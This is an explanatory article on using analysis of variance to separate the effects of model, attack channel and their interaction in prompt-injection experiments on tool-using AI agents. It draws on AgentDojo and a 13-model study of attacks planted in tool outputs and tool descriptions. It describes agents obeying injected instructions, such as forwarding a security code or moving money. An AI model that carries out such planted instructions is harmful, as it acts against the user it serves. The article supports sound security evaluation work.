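# Variance decomposition in AI security experiments: separating the effects of model, attack channel and their interaction

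## What does it mean to split attack outcomes between model, channel and interaction?

Analysis of variance is a family of statistical methods that divide the variation in a set of measurements among its possible sources. Security researchers can use it to study attacks on AI systems. They run one attack against several AI models, deliver it through several channels, and record whether each attempt succeeds. They then divide the variation in success into a part associated with the model, a part associated with the channel, and a part associated with particular pairings of model and channel, which statisticians call the interaction.

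### Agents, prompt injection and two channels

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that perform tasks such as searching an inbox or making a bank transfer. The software around the model gives it the user's request and a written description of every available tool. When the model writes a call to a tool, the software runs the function and returns the result as text. The model then either calls another tool or answers the user.

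Instructions and data therefore reach the model in the same form, and it has no formal way to tell them apart (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting the attacker's instructions into the text the model reads, and the model may carry them out. In a direct injection, the attacker types them in as the user to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, he plants them in material that the agent will come across while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward a security code to an outside address.

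A channel (some papers call it a surface) is the place where attack text enters a system. An attacker can reach a tool-using agent through at least two channels. One is the text that a tool returns, as with the planted email. The other is the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does and where somebody who controls the tool can insert instructions. The model reads the description before it chooses any tool, so it is exposed to an attack there even if it never calls that tool. It is exposed to an attack in a tool's output only after it calls the tool.

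AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues, shows how researchers measure such attacks. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, which are legitimate requests, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 test cases, and the four settings together make 629. After each run, a short program checks the simulated setting to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved (whether the money moved, for example) and returns yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

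An attempt is one run of one attack against one model, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Evaluators commonly publish one such rate for each model. In AgentDojo's standard set-up, the attack text sits in the data that tools return, so the rate describes the model under attack through that channel, though readers tend to interpret it more broadly. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which moved identical attack text between two channels on 13 models, criticises single-channel evaluations for implicitly treating the score as a property of the model. The score may reflect the model itself, a channel that is dangerous for every model, or a weakness of this model in this channel only, and a single rate is not enough to tell which.

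### Main effects and interaction in a two-by-two table

To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to vary both the model and the channel. A variable that the experimenter changes is called a factor, and its values are called levels. Here the factors are model (levels A and B) and channel (levels tool output and tool description), which give four combinations, called cells. Suppose the experimenter makes 100 attempts in each cell. The success rates below are invented.

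In the simplest case only the model matters:

| Model matters | Tool output | Tool description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The main effect of a factor is the difference it makes on average over the levels of the other factor. The main effect of model in this table is 60 percentage points, from the right-hand column, and the main effect of channel is zero, from the bottom row. If only the channel matters, the same four rates change places:

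| Channel matters | Tool output | Tool description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A further arrangement of the same rates is a full crossover, in which each model is weak where the other is strong:

| Crossover | Tool output | Tool description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
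| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both main effects are now zero, because the two models have the same average and so do the two channels, yet the cells differ as much as they did before. The interaction is the part of the cell differences that the sum of the main effects does not reproduce. When only the model matters, adding 30 points to the overall average of 50% for model A, or subtracting 30 for model B, gives every cell exactly, so the interaction is zero. In the crossover, the main effects add nothing to the 50% average and every cell is 30 points away from it, so the interaction accounts for all of the differences between cells.

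A tester who used only tool outputs would have seen 80% for model A and 20% for model B in both the crossover table and the table where only the model matters. A tester who tried both channels on model A alone would have seen 80% for tool outputs and 20% for the other channel in both the crossover table and the table where only the channel matters. Neither tester could have told which table was true, however many attempts they made.

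Model and channel can interact even when the same model is weaker in every channel. Suppose that moving the attack from tool output to tool description lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% for model A and from 20% to 10% for model B. Model A is weaker in both channels, but its rate falls by 40 points and model B's by 10, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is none in ratios, since the move halves both rates. The size of an interaction, and sometimes its existence, therefore depends on the scale of measurement. Frank Yates, a statistician who did much to develop these designs, wrote in *Complex Experiments* (1935) that the rule that effects add up is one the statistician imposes provisionally and is not contained in the data.

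### Where the method comes from

Ronald Fisher developed most of this method on farm data. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) traces the word "variance" to Fisher's 1918 paper on inheritance, which attributed fractions of the variation in traits such as human stature to different causes. A year later Fisher joined the agricultural research station at Rothamsted. The first published analysis of variance table appeared in Fisher and Mackenzie's *Studies in crop variation. II* (1923), with entries for variety, manure and their interaction. The main aim was to test the interaction, because farmers and scientists often assumed that potato varieties differ in their response to manures, and Fisher and Mackenzie thought the evidence for this was inadequate.

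In 1926 Rothamsted's director, John Russell, advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. Fisher answered the same year, in *The arrangement of field experiments*, that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". He recommended what he called complex experiments and later writers call factorial ones, in which the experimenter tries every level of one factor with every level of the others. According to Speed, Fisher could not then have named a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on his principles. Yates describes an earlier use of this layout in a barley field at Rothamsted, where strips of mineral fertiliser ran across strips of nitrogen fertiliser from 1852.

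Yates explained the advantage with an imaginary dispute between two experimenters. One tests fertilisers on a single variety of a crop, while the other tests varieties at a single level of fertiliser. The second finds that a different variety is best, so the fertiliser results apply to a variety that nobody will grow. The first can object that the variety trials used a level of fertiliser that nobody will apply. Neither can show that their findings carry over, because neither has tested several varieties at several levels of fertiliser. Two security teams could have the same dispute if one compared models through tool outputs and the other compared channels on model A. With the results in the crossover table, they would correctly report that model B is safer than A through tool outputs, and that tool descriptions are safer than tool outputs for model A. But someone who combined these findings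 and deployed model B without any check on tool descriptions would have chosen a combination with an 80% attack success rate.

The same problem can occur in a milder form in real data. In a trial on peas that Yates analysed, nitrogen increased the yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash and by 19.6 pounds with it. If that difference was real, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on ground already treated with potash would have dismissed its effect as trivial. Yates's test could not distinguish the difference from ordinary variation between plots, and he recommended using the average response to nitrogen as the best estimate until further trials showed a consistent interaction.

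Crossing the factors also takes fewer attempts than changing one at a time. In each invented table, the same 400 attempts compare both the models and the channels, with 200 attempts on each side of each comparison. A tester who changes one factor at a time needs a starting cell, a cell with the other model and a cell with the other channel. With 200 attempts in each cell, that takes 600 attempts and still leaves model B untested under attack through tool descriptions. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) recounts a further reason from Fisher: a difference between models that holds up while the channel varies supports a broader conclusion than one obtained under fixed conditions.

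The saving shrinks when there is an interaction, because the evaluator then needs to compare the models within each channel, 100 attempts against 100. The standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) grows by a factor of about 1.4. Walwyn and colleagues describe a tradition in British clinical trials in which researchers cross two treatments only when they expect no interaction, and so can evaluate both with the same patients. In the older tradition of Fisher and Yates, researchers cross factors partly to measure the interaction. Attack experiments seem to belong to the older tradition, because an evaluator has little reason to assume that every model responds the same way to a change of channel.

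### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Fisher's plots gave yields in pounds, whereas an attempt gives only success or failure. Analysts score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and the average score is then the attack success rate, written *p*. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A success lies 1 − *p* above the mean, and a share *p* of the attempts are successes; a failure lies *p* below it, and a share 1 − *p* are failures. The variance is therefore

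*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variance is highest at a success rate of 50%, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.16 at 80% or 20%, to 0.0475 at 5%, and to zero when attacks always fail or always succeed. The success rate alone determines the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, whereas two fields with the same average yield can have very different variances.

Information about an attempt "explains" variance to the extent that it reduces the error in guessing the attempt's score. Suppose someone has to guess the score of an attempt drawn at random from the crossover table. With no other information, the best guess is the overall rate, 0.5, and its average squared error is the total variance, 0.25. If the guesser knows which cell the attempt came from, the best guess is that cell's rate, 0.8 or 0.2, and the average squared error falls to 0.16. The reduction is 0.09 out of 0.25,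 so the cells explain 36% of the variance. This figure is the same for all three invented tables because they contain the same four rates. The tables differ in whether the 36% is due to the model, the channel or, in the crossover, the interaction.

The parts add up to the total only when distances are squared. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and in the crossover it is 0.3 between cells, 0.4 within them and 0.5 in total. The first two don't sum to the third, but their squares do sum to its square (0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25). The textbook chapter *Partitioning variance* likens this to the sides of a right-angled triangle. In the chapter's example of Scottish hill races, distance, climb and the runner's sex account for 94% of the variance in winning times. Yes-or-no outcomes seldom allow so high a figure. Even a gap between 20% and 80%, which is large to anyone choosing a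 model, leaves 64% of the variance within cells, because each attempt is scored 0 or 1.

That 64% includes variation between tasks as well as any randomness between repeated attempts. Each cell in an experiment on AgentDojo pools many pairs of user task and injection task, and the attacker's goals range from a single step to twenty, and from sending an ordinary email to giving away an authentication code. Even if the injection task completely determined the result within each cell, so that a repeated attempt always ended the same way, an analysis by model and channel would leave 64% of the variance unexplained until the experimenter added the injection task as a factor.

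## How is the decomposition calculated?

Sakib and colleagues ran a small experiment outside AgentDojo that is simple enough to decompose by hand. They wanted to check whether models' different reactions to the two channels were peculiar to AgentDojo, so they wrote four scenarios of their own, in which the attacker tries to steal a document, steal contact details, redirect a payment or delete a file. Each scenario includes a tool that the attacker controls, and identical attack text sits either in that tool's output or in its description. Four models, four scenarios, two channels and five repetitions make 160 attempts, or 20 in each cell. (The caption to their results gives 40, which does not fit the total of 160. The variance shares are the same with either number.)

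| Attack success rate | Tool output | Tool description | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Average | 47.5% | 72.5% | 60% |

Sakib and colleagues treat this experiment as a qualitative replication and did not publish a variance decomposition of it, but the calculation requires only the eight rates.

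### The parts of a single score

The calculation starts from individual attempts. The textbook chapter *ANOVA with Interaction* writes every observation as an overall mean plus an effect of the first factor, an effect of the second, an interaction effect and an error. For an attack experiment, let *y* be the score of one attempt (1 or 0), *p* the overall success rate, *m* the average rate of the model, *c* the average rate of the channel, and *r* the rate in the attempt's own cell. Then

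*y* − *p* = (*m* − *p*) + (*c* − *p*) + (*r* − *m* − *c* + *p*) + (*y* − *r*).

This equation holds for any numbers, because everything on the right cancels except *y* and −*p*. The brackets are, in order, the model part, the channel part, the interaction part and the residual. The interaction part is the cell's rate minus the rate that the two main effects predict, which is *m* + *c* − *p*.

For example, a failed attack on GPT-4.1 through a tool description scores 0. The overall success rate is 0.6. The average rate is 0.15 higher for GPT-4.1 and 0.125 higher for tool descriptions, so the main effects alone would give this cell a rate of 0.875. Its actual rate is 0.5, so the interaction part is 0.5 − 0.875 = −0.375. The residual is the attempt's score minus the cell's rate, or −0.5. The four parts add up to 0.15 + 0.125 − 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.6, which is the attempt's score minus the overall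 rate.

To get from single scores to variance, the analyst squares each part and adds up the squares over all attempts. The results are called sums of squares, and in a balanced design, one with the same number of attempts in every cell, they satisfy the identity

total = model + channel + interaction + residual.

Squaring a sum of four parts also produces products of one part with another, so the sums of squares add up to the total only if these products cancel over the whole experiment. The products of model and channel parts cancel because each model has as many attempts in one channel as in the other. For example, GPT-4.1's model part of 0.15 is multiplied by a channel part of −0.125 exactly as often as by one of +0.125. The products with the residual cancel because the residuals in each cell add up to zero, while the other parts are constant within the cell. The products of the interaction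 parts with the main effects cancel because the interaction parts add up to zero along every row and down every column. If the cells have different numbers of attempts, the products of model and channel parts generally don't cancel, and the sums of squares no longer add up to the total.

Suppose there are *a* models, *b* channels and *n* attempts in each cell, and let Σ mean "add up over all levels, cells or attempts" as the row requires:

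| Term | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Model | *bn* × Σ(*m* − *p*)² | *a* − 1 |
| Channel | *an* × Σ(*c* − *p*)² | *b* − 1 |
| Interaction | *n* × Σ(*r* − *m* − *c* + *p*)² | (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) |
| Residual | Σ(*y* − *r*)² | *ab*(*n* − 1) |
| Total | Σ(*y* − *p*)² | *abn* − 1 |

A term's degrees of freedom are the number of its values that can vary independently. The four models' averages have to average 0.6, so any three of them determine the fourth, and the model term has 3 degrees of freedom. The channel term has 1 for the same reason. In the interaction, every row and every column has to add up to zero, so three entries in one column determine the other five. Each of the eight cells contributes 19 to the residual, because 19 of its scores and its rate determine the twentieth score. The textbook chapter *Inference for Two-Way ANOVA* notes that the degrees of freedom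 add up in the same way as the sums of squares when all groups are the same size, and here the total is 3 + 1 + 3 + 152 = 159.

### The four-model experiment worked by hand

The two channels' averages, 0.475 and 0.725, each differ from the overall rate by 0.125. Each of the 160 attempts therefore adds 0.125² to the sum of squares for channel, which is 160 × 0.125² = 2.5.

The models' averages differ from the overall rate by −0.1, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.1. The squares of these differences add up to 0.045, and each model has 40 attempts, so the sum of squares for model is 40 × 0.045 = 1.8.

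For the interaction, the analyst works out *r* − *m* − *c* + *p* in each cell:

| Interaction part | Tool output | Tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.125 | +0.125 |

The eight squares add up to 0.625, and with 20 attempts in each cell the sum of squares is 12.5.

The residual can be calculated from the cells' success rates alone. In a cell with success rate *r*, the average squared distance of the scores from that rate is *r*(1 − *r*), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. This is zero in the three cells where attacks always failed or always succeeded. It is 0.25 for GPT-4.1 under attack through tool descriptions, 0.2275 in both of Qwen's cells and 0.1875 in both of Llama's. The average over the eight cells is 0.135, so the residual for all 160 scores is 160 × 0.135 = 21.6.

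The total can be checked separately. The overall rate is 0.6, so the variance of all the scores is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Multiplying this by the number of scores, 160, gives 38.4, which equals 1.8 + 2.5 + 12.5 + 21.6.

| Term | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.8 | 3 | 0.600 | 4.2 | 4.7% |
| Channel | 2.5 | 1 | 2.500 | 17.6 | 6.5% |
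| Interaction | 12.5 | 3 | 4.167 | 29.3 | 32.6% |
| Residual | 21.6 | 152 | 0.142 | | 56.3% |
| Total | 38.4 | 159 | | | 100% |

The interaction is almost three times as large as the two main effects combined. Gemini and GPT-4.1 account for 90% of it because their interaction parts are three times as large as those of the other two models, and the calculation squares these parts.

Qwen adds as much to the interaction as Llama, even though Qwen's success rate is 65% through both channels and Llama's rises by 50 points. This is because the interaction measures how far the channel's effect on each model departs from its average effect in this group of models. Moving the attack to the tool description raises success by 25 points on average, so Qwen's change of zero and Llama's change of 50 are both 25 points from the average.

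The average change between channels comes entirely from Gemini. Without Gemini, GPT-4.1's fall of 50 points and Llama's rise of 50 would cancel, so the channel's share would be zero and Qwen would contribute nothing to the interaction. The interaction's share would drop from 32.6% to 17.9%. With so few models in the experiment, a single model can determine how large each term is.

As in the invented tables, the residual includes differences between tasks (here the four scenarios) as well as any randomness between repetitions.

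### The F test

The sum of squares for interaction is almost never exactly zero, even when the models' true success rates have no interaction, because each cell's rate is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. The F test compares the measured interaction with the amount that chance would produce. The analyst divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom to get a mean square, then divides the interaction mean square by the residual mean square to get F. If there is no true interaction, both mean squares estimate the same variance, so F should be close to 1.

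Here F is 4.167 / 0.142 = 29.3. With 3 and 152 degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a value above about 2.7 in 5% of experiments, so the test easily rejects the hypothesis of no interaction. The main effects are also significant at the 5% level, with an F of 17.6 for channel and 4.2 for model.

F depends on the number of attempts as well as the size of the effect. With 40 attempts in each cell and the same success rates, every sum of squares would double and every share would stay the same, but F for the interaction would rise from 29.3 to about 60. A large F is therefore evidence that an interaction exists, but even a small interaction can produce a large F if the experiment is big enough.

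According to the university workbook *Two-way ANOVA with interaction*, the test assumes that observations are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance in every cell. Scores of 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, the variance in these cells runs from zero to 0.25, and five repetitions at temperature zero (a setting that makes a model's output nearly repeatable) may be near copies of one another. The F of 29.3 is therefore better treated as a rough signal than as a source of an exact probability. The sums of squares don't depend on these assumptions, since they only describe the scores the experiment produced.

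A significant main effect can also mislead when the interaction is strong. The course notes *Balanced 2-Way ANOVA* (2008) advise students to test the interaction first, because the tests for main effects are meaningful only if the interaction is not significant. That is stricter than necessary, since an average over the models tested is still a fact about those models. But the channel effect of 25 points in this experiment matches none of the four models, whose changes are +100, −50, 0 and +50 points.

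### Eta squared, partial eta squared and omega squared

Researchers describe the size of an effect with several measures that have similar names, and any of them may appear in a paper as the "variance explained". Eta squared is the plain share of the total:

eta squared = term / total.

The interaction's share is 12.5 / 38.4 = 32.6%. The shares of the model, the channel, the interaction and the residual add up to 100%.

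Partial eta squared leaves the other effects out of the denominator:

partial eta squared = term / (term + residual).

This gives 12.5 / (12.5 + 21.6) = 36.7%, the interaction's share of the variation that remains after removing the two main effects. Each term has its own denominator, so adding the values for different terms doesn't give a meaningful total. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, observes that psychologists mostly report partial eta squared because their software prints it. They report it even in analyses with a single factor, where it equals eta squared.

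Omega squared corrects for chance. Eta squared is too high on average, since random differences between cells add to the sum of squares of every term. The amount that chance is expected to add is the term's degrees of freedom multiplied by the residual mean square, so omega squared subtracts it:

omega squared = (term − degrees of freedom × residual mean square) / (total + residual mean square).

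In the four-model experiment, chance accounts for about 3 × 0.142 = 0.43 of the 12.5, and omega squared is 31.3%. The correction matters more when there are many cells and few attempts in each. With 13 models, two channels and five attempts per cell, the interaction would have 12 of the 129 degrees of freedom. If neither factor had any true effect, chance alone would give the interaction an eta squared of about 9% on average.

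The three measures lie within about five points of one another in the four-model experiment, but this is not typical. The workbook *Two-way ANOVA with interaction* includes an exercise on a car's roadholding with two types of tyre and three shock absorber settings. The notes *Balanced 2-Way ANOVA* contain an example in which one factor accounts for 94% of the total. A further case comes from research on language models. Zhou and Chan (2026), in *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems*, measured how accurately models from three families sorted requests into four categories, using four different ways of packaging the model's output (which they call modes). The table gives all three measures for the interaction in each experiment, calculated from the published sums of squares or F values:

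| Interaction in | Eta squared | Partial eta squared | Omega squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-model attack experiment | 32.6% | 36.7% | 31.3% |
| Tyres and shock absorbers | 5.6% | 10.9% | −2.0% |
| Example with one dominant factor | 1.5% | 27.9% | 0.2% |
| Accuracy in sorting requests | 13.5% | 96.0% | 13.4% |

The value for the tyres is negative because the interaction was smaller than chance would usually produce (F = 0.73). Analysts normally report such values as zero. In the example with one dominant factor, the interaction is trivial by eta squared but looks substantial by partial eta squared, even though its F of 1.16 is well within the range of chance.

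Zhou and Chan's result shows how much the choice can affect a paper's conclusions. They report partial eta squared values of 0.952 for the model family, 0.993 for the mode and 0.960 for the interaction. These add up to 2.9, so they can't be shares of one total. Yet Zhou and Chan compare them directly and describe the interaction as "only slightly below" the mode in size. Multiplying each F value by its degrees of freedom gives the sums of squares in units of the residual mean square. Dividing these by the total, including the residual, gives ordinary shares of 74.9% for the mode, 13.5% for the interaction, 11.0% for the model family and 0.6% for the residual. The mode accounts for more than five times as much variation as the interaction. This difference is hard to see in partial eta squared because the residual is tiny, and any term much larger than the residual gets a value close to 1.

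The residual is tiny partly because Zhou and Chan analysed averages. Each of their 48 data points is the accuracy over 324 requests, and averaging removes nearly all the variation between single requests. The same calculation on single requests, scored as right or wrong, gives the interaction only about 2% of the variance. In the four-model attack experiment, replacing the 160 scores with the eight success rates would remove the residual and raise the interaction's share from 32.6% to 74.4%, even though the attacks would be the same. Shares of variance are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the data were single attempts or averages.

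Partial eta squared also depends on which other factors the analyst includes. Lakens compares two sets of scores with averages of 7.7 and 8.7. Partial eta squared for the difference is 0.26 if the scores come from different people and 0.71 if the same people were measured twice, because the second design removes differences between people from the residual. Adding the scenario as a factor in the four-model experiment could have a similar effect. If the scenario and its interactions accounted for half of the residual, partial eta squared for the interaction of model and channel would rise from 36.7% to 53.6%, while eta squared would stay at 32.6%.

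Eta squared or omega squared seems the better choice for comparing the terms of one balanced attack experiment, and omega squared is safer when cells are small. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on microscope slides with 72 combinations of image settings, then used omega squared to rank the settings and their pairwise interactions. They did not use the analysis to test for significance, because the same slides appeared in every combination and the observations were not independent. They carried only the largest and most consistent effect forward to a bigger experiment, because they had tried each combination on just 20 slides per benchmark. Omega squared corrects for chance differences on average, but an individual estimate from so few slides can still be far off.

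### When the share of all cells is mistaken for the interaction

A common error, and an easy one to make in software, is to report the wrong quantity as the interaction. The analyst creates a variable that combines the names of the model and the channel, so that every attempt belongs to a group such as "GPT-4.1, tool output". The analyst then calculates the sum of squares between these groups and reports it as "model × channel".

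That sum of squares contains all the differences between cells, including those due to the main effects. In the four-model experiment, the squared distances of the eight rates from 0.6 add up to 0.84, so the between-cell sum of squares is 20 × 0.84 = 16.8, or 43.8% of the total. Subtracting both main effects leaves 16.8 − 1.8 − 2.5 = 12.5 for the interaction, or 32.6% of the total. The workbook *Two-way ANOVA with interaction* uses this subtraction. The note *Formulae for interaction sums of squares (SS) in balanced designs* gives the direct formula, which squares each cell mean minus its two factor means plus the overall mean. In a balanced design the two methods must agree, so an analyst can use one to check the other.

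The larger the main effects, the more this error overstates the interaction. In the tyre exercise the between-cell share is 53.9% and the interaction is 5.6%, so the wrong label would make the interaction look nearly ten times as large as it is. In the invented table where only the model mattered, an analyst who made this mistake would report a 36% interaction where there is none.

A reader can usually spot the mistake from the degrees of freedom. The variation among eight cells has 7 degrees of freedom, whereas the interaction of four models and two channels has 3. If a paper doesn't report them, a reader who has the success rate and number of attempts for each cell can repeat the calculation.

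The first version of Sakib and colleagues' paper contains this error. Its variance table, for 6,830 attempts on 13 models, gives 0.0% for channel, 6.5% for model and 16.7% for "model × surface", and the text presents the last figure as the interaction. The success rates in the second version's appendix reproduce all three numbers, but only if 16.7% is the share of variance from all differences between the 26 pairings of model and channel. Subtracting the main effects leaves about 10.1% for the interaction. This doesn't change the paper's ordering of the three terms, but it makes the interaction about one and a half times the size of the model effect, rather than two and a half times.

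## What changes because an attack either succeeds or fails?

In the second version of their paper, Sakib and colleagues replace sums of squares with logistic regression as their main evidence for an interaction. They say they did so because attack success is binary, and logistic regression is designed for binary outcomes. Statisticians disagree about when such outcomes require this change. Some parts of analysis of variance work as well on scores of 0 and 1 as on continuous measurements such as crop yields, but others work on binary scores only under certain conditions.

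### What still holds for scores of 0 and 1

The split holds for any scores, including scores of 0 and 1, because it follows from the law of total variance, which requires no particular distribution. Under this law, the variance of a quantity equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within the groups. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how much a language model's results depend on the wording of the prompt, applies the law twice to separate the difficulty of the test items, the effect of rewording and the variation between repeated runs. It shows that the result is equivalent to a form of analysis of variance.

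The F test assumes equal variances and normally distributed scores, but cells with different success rates usually have unequal variances. Suppose two cells have true rates of 50% and two have true rates of 1%, with 100 attempts in each. The analysis averages the variances, 0.25 and 0.0099, and uses the result, 0.13, for every comparison. This gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points for the difference between any two cells. The correct figure is 7.1 points for the two cells at 50% and 1.4 points for the two at 1%. Using the average therefore makes it too easy to find a difference between the first two cells and too hard to find one between the other two.

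The F test for the interaction as a whole is less vulnerable to unequal variances in a balanced design. If there is no true interaction, both of its mean squares estimate the average of the cells' variances, so F still tends to be close to 1, although its exact distribution changes.

The normality assumption matters less in large cells, because the F test compares averages, and the average of many scores is close to normally distributed even when single scores are not. The number of attempts this takes depends on the success rate. In 100 attempts at a true rate of 50%, the number of successes varies almost symmetrically around 50. At a true rate of 1%, the distribution is skewed, with a 37% chance of no successes, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. With 20 attempts in each of two cells and a true rate of 2%, 45% of experiments would have no successes in either cell,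 leaving F undefined (zero divided by zero). The F test is therefore a reasonable approximation for large cells with moderate success rates, but a poor one for small cells where attacks rarely succeed.

### Why rare successes give small shares

The shares can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose an experiment has two equal cells, and attacks succeed three times as often in one as in the other:

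| Success rates | Difference | Share of variance between cells |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 40 points | 16.7% |
| 10% and 30% | 20 points | 6.3% |
| 1% and 3% | 2 points | 0.5% |
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.2 points | 0.05% |

The risk triples in every row, but the share falls from 16.7% to almost nothing. If the average rate is *p*, the two cells have rates of *p*/2 and 3*p*/2, so each is *p*/2 away from the average. The share is therefore

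(*p*/2)² / *p*(1 − *p*) = *p* / 4(1 − *p*).

When successes are rare, this share is close to *p*/4. If successes become ten times rarer in both cells, the share becomes about ten times smaller, even though attacks still succeed three times as often in the second cell as in the first.

In Sakib and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini, attacks in AgentDojo's bank succeeded in 20 of 45 attempts through tool outputs and 5 of 45 through tool descriptions. In the office workspace, they succeeded in 7 of 70 and 1 of 70. The success rate through tool outputs was therefore 7 times the rate through tool descriptions in the workspace and 4 times in the bank, but the channel accounts for less of the variance in the workspace, 3.4% compared with 13.8% in the bank.

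An effect that explains a small share of the variance can still be statistically clear. With 1,000 attempts in each cell, success rates of 1% and 3% give an F of about 10, well above the 5% threshold of 3.8. The difference can also matter in practice, because an attacker can try again. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 39% at a rate of 1% and 78% at a rate of 3%.

The share also stays the same if successes and failures are swapped. Attack success rates of 97% and 99% give a share of 0.5%, as do rates of 1% and 3%. The difference between 97% and 99% hardly matters to someone choosing between two systems, since both nearly always fail to stop the attack.

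### Odds and logistic regression

Logistic regression replaces the success rate with the log-odds of success, which have no upper or lower limit. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, *p*/(1 − *p*), so success rates of 20%, 50% and 80% give odds of 0.25, 1 and 4. The log-odds, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39, 0 and 1.39 at those three rates. They go to minus infinity as the success rate approaches zero and to plus infinity as it approaches 100%.

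A logistic regression with main effects only adds up effects on this scale:

log-odds of success = baseline + model effect + channel effect.

Adding a number to the log-odds multiplies the odds. If the channel effect is 1.79, moving the attack from tool output to tool description multiplies the odds of success by *e*^1.79, or about 6, for every model. This multiplier is the odds ratio. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, note that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of two probabilities when both are small, and that researchers often read it that way even when the probabilities are not small. The odds ratio is 3.1 when the success rate rises from 1% to 3% and 6 when it rises from 20% to 60%, although the rate triples in both cases.

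The regression with an interaction has one more term:

log-odds of success = baseline + model effect + channel effect + interaction.

The interaction term lets the channel's odds ratio differ between models. With two models, raising *e* to the power of the interaction coefficient gives one model's odds ratio divided by the other's. Norton and colleagues warn that researchers commonly mistake this ratio of odds ratios for an odds ratio.

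### A likelihood-ratio test for the interaction

To test for an interaction, the analyst fits the regression with and without it and compares the two likelihoods. A regression's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed results, and the software chooses the coefficients that maximize it. The regression with the interaction always fits at least as well because it has more coefficients to adjust, so the likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If there is no true interaction, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose mean and degrees of freedom both equal the number of added coefficients.

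In the four-model experiment, the best regression without an interaction has an odds ratio of 3.1 for moving the attack to the tool description. The next table compares its predictions with the actual rates.

| Predicted rate (actual rate) | Tool output | Tool description | Contribution to the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 36% (0%) | 64% (100%) | 36.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% (100%) | 85% (50%) | 30.9 |
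| Qwen3-32B | 53% (65%) | 77% (65%) | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% (25%) | 64% (75%) | 2.3 |

For Gemini, all 20 attacks through tool outputs failed and all 20 through tool descriptions succeeded. The simpler regression gives each of these 40 outcomes a probability of 0.637. The regression with the interaction can match every cell's rate, so it gives each outcome a probability of 1. The difference in log-likelihood is 40 × 0.450 = 18.0, and doubling it gives Gemini's contribution to the likelihood-ratio statistic, 36.0. The contributions of the four models add up to about 72, on 3 degrees of freedom. If there were no interaction, the total would exceed 7.8 in only 5% of experiments. The F test also supports an interaction, and Gemini and GPT-4.1 account for most of it in both analyses.

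The test's result is not always so clear. Course notes from the University of Toronto analyse 348 throws, scored as hits or misses, from three spots and with either hand. Spot and hand each have a clear effect, but the statistic for their interaction is 5.32 on 2 degrees of freedom. A value at least that high would occur by chance 7% of the time if there were no interaction, so the data are inconclusive about whether the difference between the hands varies with the spot.

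Sakib and colleagues applied the test to all 6,830 attempts in their main experiment. Both regressions include effects for the model, the channel, the AgentDojo setting and the injection task. The larger one adds the interaction of model and channel, which takes (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 12 coefficients. The test statistic is 1036.4 on 12 degrees of freedom, compared with a 5% threshold of about 21. They report a p-value of roughly 2.8 × 10⁻²¹⁴.

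That figure assumes independent attempts and should not be taken literally, but a common odds ratio for all 13 models clearly fits the data badly. The statistic grows with the number of attempts, as F does, so it does not measure the size of the interaction. Dividing 1036.4 by twice the number of attempts gives 0.076, the average gain in log-likelihood per attempt. The regression with the interaction therefore gives the actual outcome of a typical attempt a probability about 8% higher than the simpler regression does (for example, 0.54 instead of 0.50). This modest improvement in predicting single attempts is compatible with very large differences for a few models.

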